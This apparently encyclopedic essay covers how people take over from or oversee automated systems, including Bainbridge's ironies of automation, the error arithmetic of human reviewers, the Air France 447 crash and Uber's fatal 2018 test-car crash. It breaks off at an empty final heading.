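# Human override and assistance roles in partly automated systems

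## The tasks left to people when work is partly automated

A partly automated system does most of a job and leaves the rest to people. Pilots watch an autopilot fly, remote staff advise a driverless taxi that has met a blocked lane, and lecturers check the marks a program has given exam papers. Psychologists and engineers have studied this leftover work since the middle of the twentieth century, in a field called human factors. It has become a public question again because lawmakers and AI companies so often reassure people that a person will catch a new system's mistakes.

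*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked exam marks awarded by an OpenAI language model. The researchers gave them two exercises with 41 student answers each, along with a sample solution and the model's marks, and told them that university rules required a human to check the marking. The groups had 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often still went through the answers one at a time, which they found ineffective and frustrating. In a real exam, any errors they missed would have remained in the students' marks.

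### Override, assistance and handover

In an *override*, a person replaces, reverses or stops a decision or action of an automated system, as when a lecturer changes a grading program's mark from three to five. The person starts the override, so they have to notice without being prompted that something is wrong. They have from when the output appears until it takes effect, which may be weeks for an exam mark and almost no time for a braking car. The lecturer takes control of only that one mark, and the program goes on to grade the next paper.

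*Assistance* starts from the machine's side. The system sends a request, a person supplies the information or the decision, and the system goes on doing the task. Vehicle engineers have drawn this line with more care than most, because it settles who is driving. In *remote assistance*, as the industry consortium AVSC (2023) describes it, a vehicle that meets circumstances beyond its design requests guidance from a person elsewhere, who never controls it directly. The British standards body BSI (2023) keeps driving, and any immediate safety-critical intervention, out of the term altogether. Someone who does the driving from a distance is a remote driver, and BSI's wording of 2022 gave that person authority to overrule the automated system. An *approval prompt*, which is a request that a person permit a specific action before the system carries it out, is assistance cut down to a yes or a no.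 (A no is also an override, since it stops the action.)

In a *handover*, control of the task passes from the system to a person, either at the system's request or by the person's choice. *A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving* classifies changes of control by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards. This gives four types, two of which leave the human in control. Lu and co-authors also distinguish required changes from optional ones, which separates a driver who wants to drive from one whose car has reached its limits. The terminology is inconsistent. *When terminology hinders research* proposes that "takeover" and "handover" name two parallel processes in every change of control, in which one agent takes control while the other gives it up. One word for the whole event is enough for comparing cars with hospitals and offices, so this section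 uses "handover".

How long a person has to respond depends a good deal on the *fallback state*, which is what the system does if no human help arrives. For example, a vehicle can stop at the kerb, and a benefits program can leave a case undecided. Where a safe fallback state exists, a slow answer causes delay. An aircraft in flight has no comparable fallback, so the crew must act while it keeps moving. A higher *supervision ratio*, the number of machines, agents or cases for which one person is responsible at a time, also leaves the person less time to respond.

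### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why these jobs go badly. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and drew on other people's experiments rather than her own. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

She begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and sets out to remove them. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often comes with little support. The operator also has to deal with the designer's errors. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

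An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around its target. Operators gradually lose their sense of how much to adjust, and when, if they don't use it. A veteran who has spent years watching the automation may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, and fixing it requires unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at that point, but is likely to have the opposite.

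Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first people to monitor automated plants had been manual operators and could rely on that experience, but their successors would not have it. Operators also need shorter-lived knowledge of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to pick this up, but someone who takes over in a hurry has to make decisions without it.

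One task left to operators is monitoring the automatic system. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does little to help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that a computer following fully specified rules can decide faster, and weigh more factors, than the operator, who therefore cannot check those rules in real time. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how much that judgement is worth.

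Monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails both require practice and current knowledge that people gain by doing the work, which automation has taken away. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by late 2016. After a career at the US accident investigation board, he judged that the problems she described remained open. He also mentions an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that is consistent with her argument, in which operators detected system failures better while controlling by hand than while monitoring an automated system.

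Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, accept Bainbridge's ironies of automation but argue that the wider field of human factors still treats human variability as a defect to be trained or designed away. They think systems mostly function because people vary what they do to handle the differences between the work designers imagined and the work as it turns out. If they are right, a count of operators' departures from procedure is a poor measure of their errors, because some of those departures kept the plant running.

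Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a system fails and how expensive it is to stop. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the expense. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures that unfold at intermediate speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

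For monitoring, she proposed alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms, but warned that a wall of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide the trend until it is beyond control. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even where a faster method exists.

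To keep their skills, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Bainbridge wrote that if management finds this laughable, it must provide simulator practice. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies more than set responses. Perversely, the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

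She offered these points as suggestions for discussion, and some apply to office work better than others. She noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A caseworker or an editor can often set a file aside and think, which a pilot cannot, so her point about lacking a current picture of the situation has less force in office work. Her points about lost practice and wandering attention still apply fully. An employer can also always reintroduce time pressure, as the example of 15 seconds per answer shows.

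### What human oversight is for

*Human oversight* is the ongoing monitoring of an automated system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Overrides and handovers happen as part of this job. The fullest recent definition comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to "sufficiently" mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

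In that definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained someone, so a colleague who happens to spot an error does not count as a safeguard. Because effectiveness is measured by harm, a reviewer's presence alone does not count as effective oversight. "Sufficiently" is less precise, and somebody has to set the level for each use.

Gaube and colleagues then name three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm:

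- Handover: people take over when the system fails or reaches the boundary of its competence.
- Error detection: people identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it.
- Synergy: people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would alone.

The ranking makes sense if it reflects how fine a distinction the person must make. At a handover, the system may have signaled that it failed, whereas in error detection a wrong output can look much like a right one. The "least demanding" task is still not easy, since Bainbridge's argument about lost skill concerns people who have to take over.

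According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can do any of this only if the relevant information exists and reaches them in time, they notice it and read it correctly, they have the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that fits the situation is available. An organisation that assigns the responsibility without meeting these conditions creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control. They also divide oversight into several levels. A radiologist corrects a single report, a developer reviews months of reports and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces the rules, including oversight duties such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

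*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes another irony that Bainbridge would have recognised: the people whose imperfections an AI system was built to overcome must then oversee it. How much their imperfections matter can partly be calculated.

### How a careful reviewer can add errors

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. In this theory, a person decides from uncertain cues whether something is present, and can err by missing it or by concluding it is there when it is not. The *catch rate* is the share of an automated system's errors that a reviewer detects and stops. A *false override* is an intervention that replaces a correct output with a wrong one or needlessly stops a correct action.

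If 20 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors will find 12 and miss 8. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 5 per cent of the 980 correct outputs, that adds 49 errors. Review then raises the total number of errors from 20 to 57 (8 + 49).

Neither rate looks shocking, but together they leave the reviewer with the right answer in 943 cases out of 1,000, while the system alone was right in 980. Even a reviewer who caught all 20 of the system's errors would leave 49 wrong answers if they still overrode 5 per cent of its correct ones.

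The result turns around as the system gets worse. With the same reviewer:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| 40 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 77 | 31 | 46 | 77 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Review reduces the number of errors when p × c is larger than (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The break-even point is p = f / (c + f). With c = 0.60 and f = 0.05, that is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7 per cent. As systems improve, reviewers can make fewer false overrides before review adds more errors than it removes. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of its errors, false overrides have to stay below about 1.2 per cent of correct outputs, or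 12 in 980.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer sees every output, that each output is plainly right or wrong, that the reviewer properly corrects every error they catch, and that every false override turns a right answer into a wrong one. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is often untrue. If each original error does ten times the harm of an error the reviewer introduces, as a missed tumour might compared with an unneeded second scan, review reduces the total harm from 200 units to 129. At these rates, review reduces total harm once an original error is a little more than four times as harmful as an introduced one.

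*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also includes the cost of the reviewer's time in the decision to review an entry. Let q be the probability that the entry is correct before review, r the probability that it is wrong after review, k the cost of reviewing it and L the loss from an error. Review lowers the expected loss only if q is below 1 − r − k/L. In the paper's example, r is 0.057, so even a free review makes sense only for outputs with less than a 94.3 per cent chance of being right. A single confidence threshold for sending work to a person is seldom right for all of it, because the stakes, the cost of checking and the skill of the checker differ.

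The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewer's rates of misses and false alarms stay constant when the error rate changes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1 per cent of them, even though the experimenters had told the students the proportion beforehand.

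In the worked example, a reviewer who has grown used to clean output might miss more errors but also wrongly change fewer correct items. If the reviewer caught only 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly changed only 1 per cent of the rest (invented figures, for illustration), about 22 errors would remain. That is much better than 57 but still no better than having no reviewer. The students judged images without seeing a machine's answer, so the size of the effect may differ when people check AI output. The direction of the effect is well established in other searches for rare things, such as airport baggage screening.

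Adding reviewers does not reliably help. If three people each have a probability p of being right, independently, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Epping and colleagues saw this effect in the condition with one cancerous cell in ten, where the miss rate rose as they enlarged the panel from one judge to seven. In nearly all the other conditions, larger panels made fewer errors.

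Automation bias and skill loss also change the rates over time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available, and it directly lowers the catch rate. *Skill loss* is the decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided after a system has been doing it. Researchers have looked for skill loss in pilots and doctors. Where it occurs, it can worsen both rates, because a reviewer who can no longer do the job alone is less able to judge whether to accept or change an answer.

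In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that work through many steps of a task with little direction. They argue that extended use of these systems erodes the capacities needed to oversee them. This is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents specifically as still emerging. They want developers to add deliberate points of friction that make users stop and think, and employers to rotate overseers and find ways to preserve expertise in the underlying work. The last recommendation is similar to Bainbridge's proposal that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

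## Airline pilots who take over from the autopilot

On a long flight, an autopilot holds the aircraft's height and heading for hours while two pilots watch. If it disconnects, one of them has to start flying by hand immediately, because an aircraft in the air has no safe fallback state. Airlines train pilots for this and test them regularly in simulators, so few workers are better prepared for a handover.

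The best-documented failure is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers raised both flight recorders from the seabed two years later, so investigators could follow the handover almost second by second.

### Air France 447

The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. The Airbus A330 had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris the evening before the crash. At about 2 a.m. the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring, in the left seat, was 37 and had 6,547 hours.

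Ten minutes later, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes whose pressure readings the computers use to calculate airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The controls also switched from normal law, in which the flight computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to alternate law, which lacks that protection. A stall occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle (the *angle of attack*) and loses lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

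| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | The monitoring copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree; the aircraft is close to its peak of 38,000 feet |
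| 1:32 | The monitoring copilot takes the controls, and his colleague takes them back almost at once |
| 1:37 | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4:23 | The recordings end |

The sensor fault was brief, and by the time all the speed displays agreed again, the danger came from what the pilot flying had done in the first minute. He could have stayed safe by doing very little, since in alternate law the A330 practically holds itself level and needs only moderate inputs to stop it rolling. Instead he moved the sidestick from stop to stop to control the roll while also pulling back. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which at that height it could do only by losing speed.

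The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and several times told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. Probably satisfied that the correction was under way, the monitoring copilot went back to looking for the fault. He switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data just before the original source recovered, unintentionally leaving the pilot flying with a wrong speed reading for longer. Then he began calling the captain.

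The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain came in, the copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. He didn't identify the stall either. According to the BEA, by about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered the aircraft.

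### Why the handover looked manageable on paper

Blocked probes were a known problem. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash, and that the European regulator had chosen not to require the probe change. A written procedure for unreliable airspeed also existed. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had treated the risk as under control because crews in the earlier incidents had kept roughly to their flight path.

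They had overlooked that the crews in those incidents weren't using the procedure. The investigators' study of speed failures in cruise suggested that crews never carried out its emergency manoeuvre. Those flights had ended well for other reasons, which hid the fact that the procedure was not working as a safeguard.

The plan required the crew to recognise the fault, but the cockpit gave them little help. The computers' check for several blocked probes had worked, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the lost autothrust and the change of control law, without naming the speed measurements as the cause. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. Well into the stall, the pilot flying said he had the impression that they had speed, and pulled the thrust back to idle.

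Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise, the speed readings disagreed but no messages appeared. The real event produced a stream of messages, and neither man connected it with the procedure he had rehearsed.

Another assumption in the safety model was that the stall warning was intrusive enough to make any pilot respond within seconds. But the copilots had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The margin before a stall is much smaller at cruising altitude. Almost all the crews who had heard the warning in earlier incidents found it surprising and considered it irrelevant. On flight 447, another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

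Two features of the design made the stall warning harder to believe. The *flight director*, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later came back by itself, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the angle-of-attack readings. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose up, which stopped the warning.

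A second pilot should catch this sort of mistake, but one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with a sidestick, especially at night, and the pilot flying never said what he was trying to do. The captain had also left the cockpit without formally naming the pilot flying as his replacement. The other pilot, who was more experienced and sat in the left seat, took the lead without formally taking command.

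The BEA could not determine why the pilot flying kept pulling back on the stick, since his recorded inputs and words do not reveal his intentions. Startle explains the first input fairly well. The investigators offered several possible reasons for the rest, including a wish to climb that he already had before the autopilot disconnected, attention fixed on the roll, and trust in the flight director crossbars.

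### Who was responsible

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's formal sequence of causes, which includes inconsistent speed readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". French courts have disagreed about the companies' responsibility. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in April 2023. It accepted that they had made mistakes but found no proof that these caused the crash.

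The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this on 21 May 2026. It held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had not considered the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Prosecutors had wanted the charges dropped at the first trial but asked for convictions in November 2025, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

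AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) summarises the accusations that Air France had not trained crews for iced sensors and that Airbus had done too little to warn airlines urgently or ensure that crews received training. Both companies said they would appeal the convictions, Airbus to France's highest court, so the ruling may not be final. If the convictions stand, a company that relies on a person to take over can be criminally liable for failing to prepare that person, even when the person's inputs caused the crash.

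### Which flying skills fade

The evidence that flight 447 was a case of skill loss is mixed. An internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities. But the pilot flying had gone from flying school to a highly automated Airbus in 2004, and pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude, so he may never have learned the skill he needed. A refresher course helps pilots who have lost a skill more than those who never learned it.

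In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for skill loss in pilots who had certainly learned to fly by hand. They used a simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. All 16 reported considerable early training in flying without an autopilot or flight director, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. None practised navigating with the older radio beacons that the flight computer had replaced.

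The researchers first varied how much of the flying was automated. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a *missed approach* (a climb away from the runway after abandoning a landing). In one condition the pilots steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle. In another they flew by hand from the basic instruments.

The pilots had kept these hand-eye skills fairly well. On the approach, they missed only 3 of 96 assigned speeds across the two hand-flown conditions, and none of the assigned heights. They were somewhat rusty on the missed approach, which is busier, and missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the conditions.

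The mental skills needed for flying had held up much less well. When the researchers took away the flight computer, which normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 pilots completed all three phases without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum height. The pilots could still operate the old equipment, since all but one tuned the beacon correctly, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

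One test came close to the situation on flight 447. The researchers blocked the simulated pitot system so that every airspeed display was wrong in the same way, and they disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument failures. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed the problem. But 15 of the 16 also followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Eight pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other eight had between 4 and 13. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, so the confusion of flight 447's crew seems more typical than their response to the stall.

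About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when flying by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). The researchers suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight while the computer flew it, and so lost the habit of thinking it through.

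That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Nobody had tested these 16 volunteers years earlier, so the decline is inferred from their reported training. Someone who is generally less attentive might both daydream more and fly worse, even if automation had no effect. The difference between manual and cognitive skills does match an experiment published in 1971 by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their control skills well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

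Later research suggests that pilots' hand-flying skills are a little less secure than they had seemed. In a simulator study published by Haslbeck and Hoermann in 2016, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Control skills therefore seem to need recent practice too, even if they fade more slowly than other flying skills.

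### More automation and worse failures

Pilots may be one case of a wider pattern that psychologists call the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more of a task a system does, the better things go while it works, and the worse people do when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments with which the group had supported this claim in 2014. ("DOA" is degree of automation.)

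The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and compared this ranking with that of people's performance. The correlation, which can range from −1 to +1, averaged +0.51 for routine performance, so more automation generally went with better results. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. People also tended to know less about what was going on as automation increased (−0.29).

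Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action, or, like an autopilot, carry the action out. The drop was steepest when automation went from helping with analysis to also choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two levels, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. This is likely because people keep the situation in mind when they still have to choose what to do, but not when they watch a system choose.

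The −0.90 calls for some caution because, judging from the results for each study, only two of the six experiments appear to have contributed to it, and members of the same research group ran both. The method also recorded only the order of the conditions, so it shows how consistently performance fell, not how far. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the claim on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, where a computer system helped crews run test procedures at several degrees of automation. The researchers found no loss of performance at the higher degrees, and on their measure the operators' awareness of the situation improved. They concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

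Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated failure was in the plant, not in the automation. A valve stuck while the computer help kept working, so it is not surprising that the help did no harm. They added that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews per condition, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern. The objection about the valve is strong, because a test of automation failure has to make the automation fail. But the meta-analysis still has its own weakness. Wickens and colleagues concede that they had too few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open.

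### Practice and the second pilot

Casner and colleagues recommended that pilots fly more often from basic instruments, since following the flight director's cues by hand probably does too little to keep their instrument scanning sharp. They suggested maintaining cognitive skills through more frequent practice, perhaps on computer-based simulators, or through closer monitoring of the automation in flight. They had doubts about monitoring, because people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails. Practice does not always help either. Pilots who said they rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better in the failure tests, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar faults.

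Regulators have since changed what pilots rehearse. A 2013 American rule, fully in effect since 2019, requires simulator training in full stalls, loss of reliable airspeed and recovery from *upsets*, meaning extreme attitudes or speeds. European rules also require upset-recovery training. Manufacturers rewrote the stall drill so that pilots lower the nose before adjusting thrust. This addresses an error on flight 447, where the pilot flying combined maximum thrust with a raised nose, a strategy the BEA likened to the one recommended at low altitude.

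The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. This resembles Bainbridge's proposal of a short manual period in every shift, but is voluntary. Pilots can fly by hand on departures and arrivals, but cruising at high altitude normally requires an autopilot, so they still have to practise manual flying at that altitude in simulators.

Airlines now mostly call the pilot who is not at the controls the "pilot monitoring", where they used to say "pilot not flying", and they expect that person to watch the flight path, call out deviations and take control if necessary. On flight 447, the monitoring copilot called out the climb but returned to the messages before the aircraft was stable. He might have kept watching the flight path if it had been more clearly his priority.

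Pilots still expect trouble when they enter a simulator, even if instructors vary the faults. The BEA pointed out that trainees more or less know which failures are coming, so they learn the manoeuvre without the shock.

### Safer flying, and the case for fewer pilots

Automation has still very probably made flying safer. The rate of fatal airliner accidents per flight has fallen more than tenfold since the early 1970s, while automation spread. According to figures from Airbus, which has an obvious interest, the generation of jets with computer-enforced flight limits has the lowest rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents. Those jets also have better engines and terrain warnings, so automation may not explain all of the improvement. But it is fairly clear how the limits help, since in normal law the A330's computers would have prevented the stall.

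Suppose automation lowers the risk of an accident on a routine flight by *a*, hands control back on a fraction *f* of flights, and adds a risk *d* each time it does so. It makes flying safer overall if *a* is greater than *f* × *d*. With invented figures of one handover in 10,000 flights and one extra crash in 100 handovers, automation has to prevent more than one crash per million flights to make flying safer. Automation can therefore have a terrible record in handovers and still have a good record overall, as long as handovers are rare. Better training lowers the risk added by each handover (*d*), and the better probes make handovers less frequent (*f*).

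Some manufacturers and airlines have also concluded that one pilot could be enough during cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research it had commissioned on these "extended minimum-crew operations". The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It identified risks including a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up.

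Flight 447 can be used to argue both for and against single-pilot cockpits. Two pilots at the controls did not save the aircraft, and a cockpit designed for one could keep the autopilot engaged through a brief sensor fault, avoiding a sudden handover. But the only effective correction in the first minute came from the second pilot, when he noticed the climb. A lone pilot would have had to rely on a resting colleague. The captain, who had been resting, arrived less than a minute after his colleague first called him, and by then the aircraft was already falling with its nose up.

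## The safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash

A *safety driver* sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car, watches the road, and takes control if the car is about to make a mistake. The safety driver may get no signal that anything has gone wrong, whereas the pilots of flight 447 heard their autopilot disconnect.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the 44-year-old safety driver, was alone in the car. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board compared the car's log of what its sensors detected with video showing where Vasquez was looking.

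### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, on a dry road with working street lights. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | "Other", not moving | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | |
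| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1.0 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
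| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The radar detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, early enough for the car to stop. But the software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict where it would go, and whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions. Herzberg therefore kept reappearing as a new object with no history of movement. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict a path, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would keep travelling along that lane.

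The automated driving system never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber did train its safety drivers for such crossings, using motorised dummies that stepped into the road on a closed course. Several drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over. Uber introduced this delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The car then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise,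 it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

When the suppression began, the car was doing about 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres left. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, stopping in that distance would have taken a steady deceleration (v²/2d) of about 8.4 metres per second squared. That was more than Uber allowed, but less than the 9.0 that Tempe police measured for this car on this road. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg if it had braked immediately, but at far less than the actual 39 mph.

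The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two computers. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the manufacturer, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed track.

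With both forms of automatic braking unavailable, the only remaining safeguard was Vasquez.

### A failure without an alarm

At that moment, Vasquez had to start an override herself rather than respond to a handover. A proper handover had occurred earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system alerted her that it was disengaging and she took manual control three seconds later. In the fatal failure, the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip, so no detected fault could have triggered an earlier alert.

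The NTSB found that Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. On the same stretch of road during the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet she used to report events, but its log showed that she had not touched it.

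The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg or made the crash less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver looking ahead could then have seen her. Full braking had to start about two seconds before impact. That left the driver 1.9 seconds after the curve to notice her and react, or 3.5 seconds counting from when the car first detected her.

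### How long people can watch, and how fast they take over

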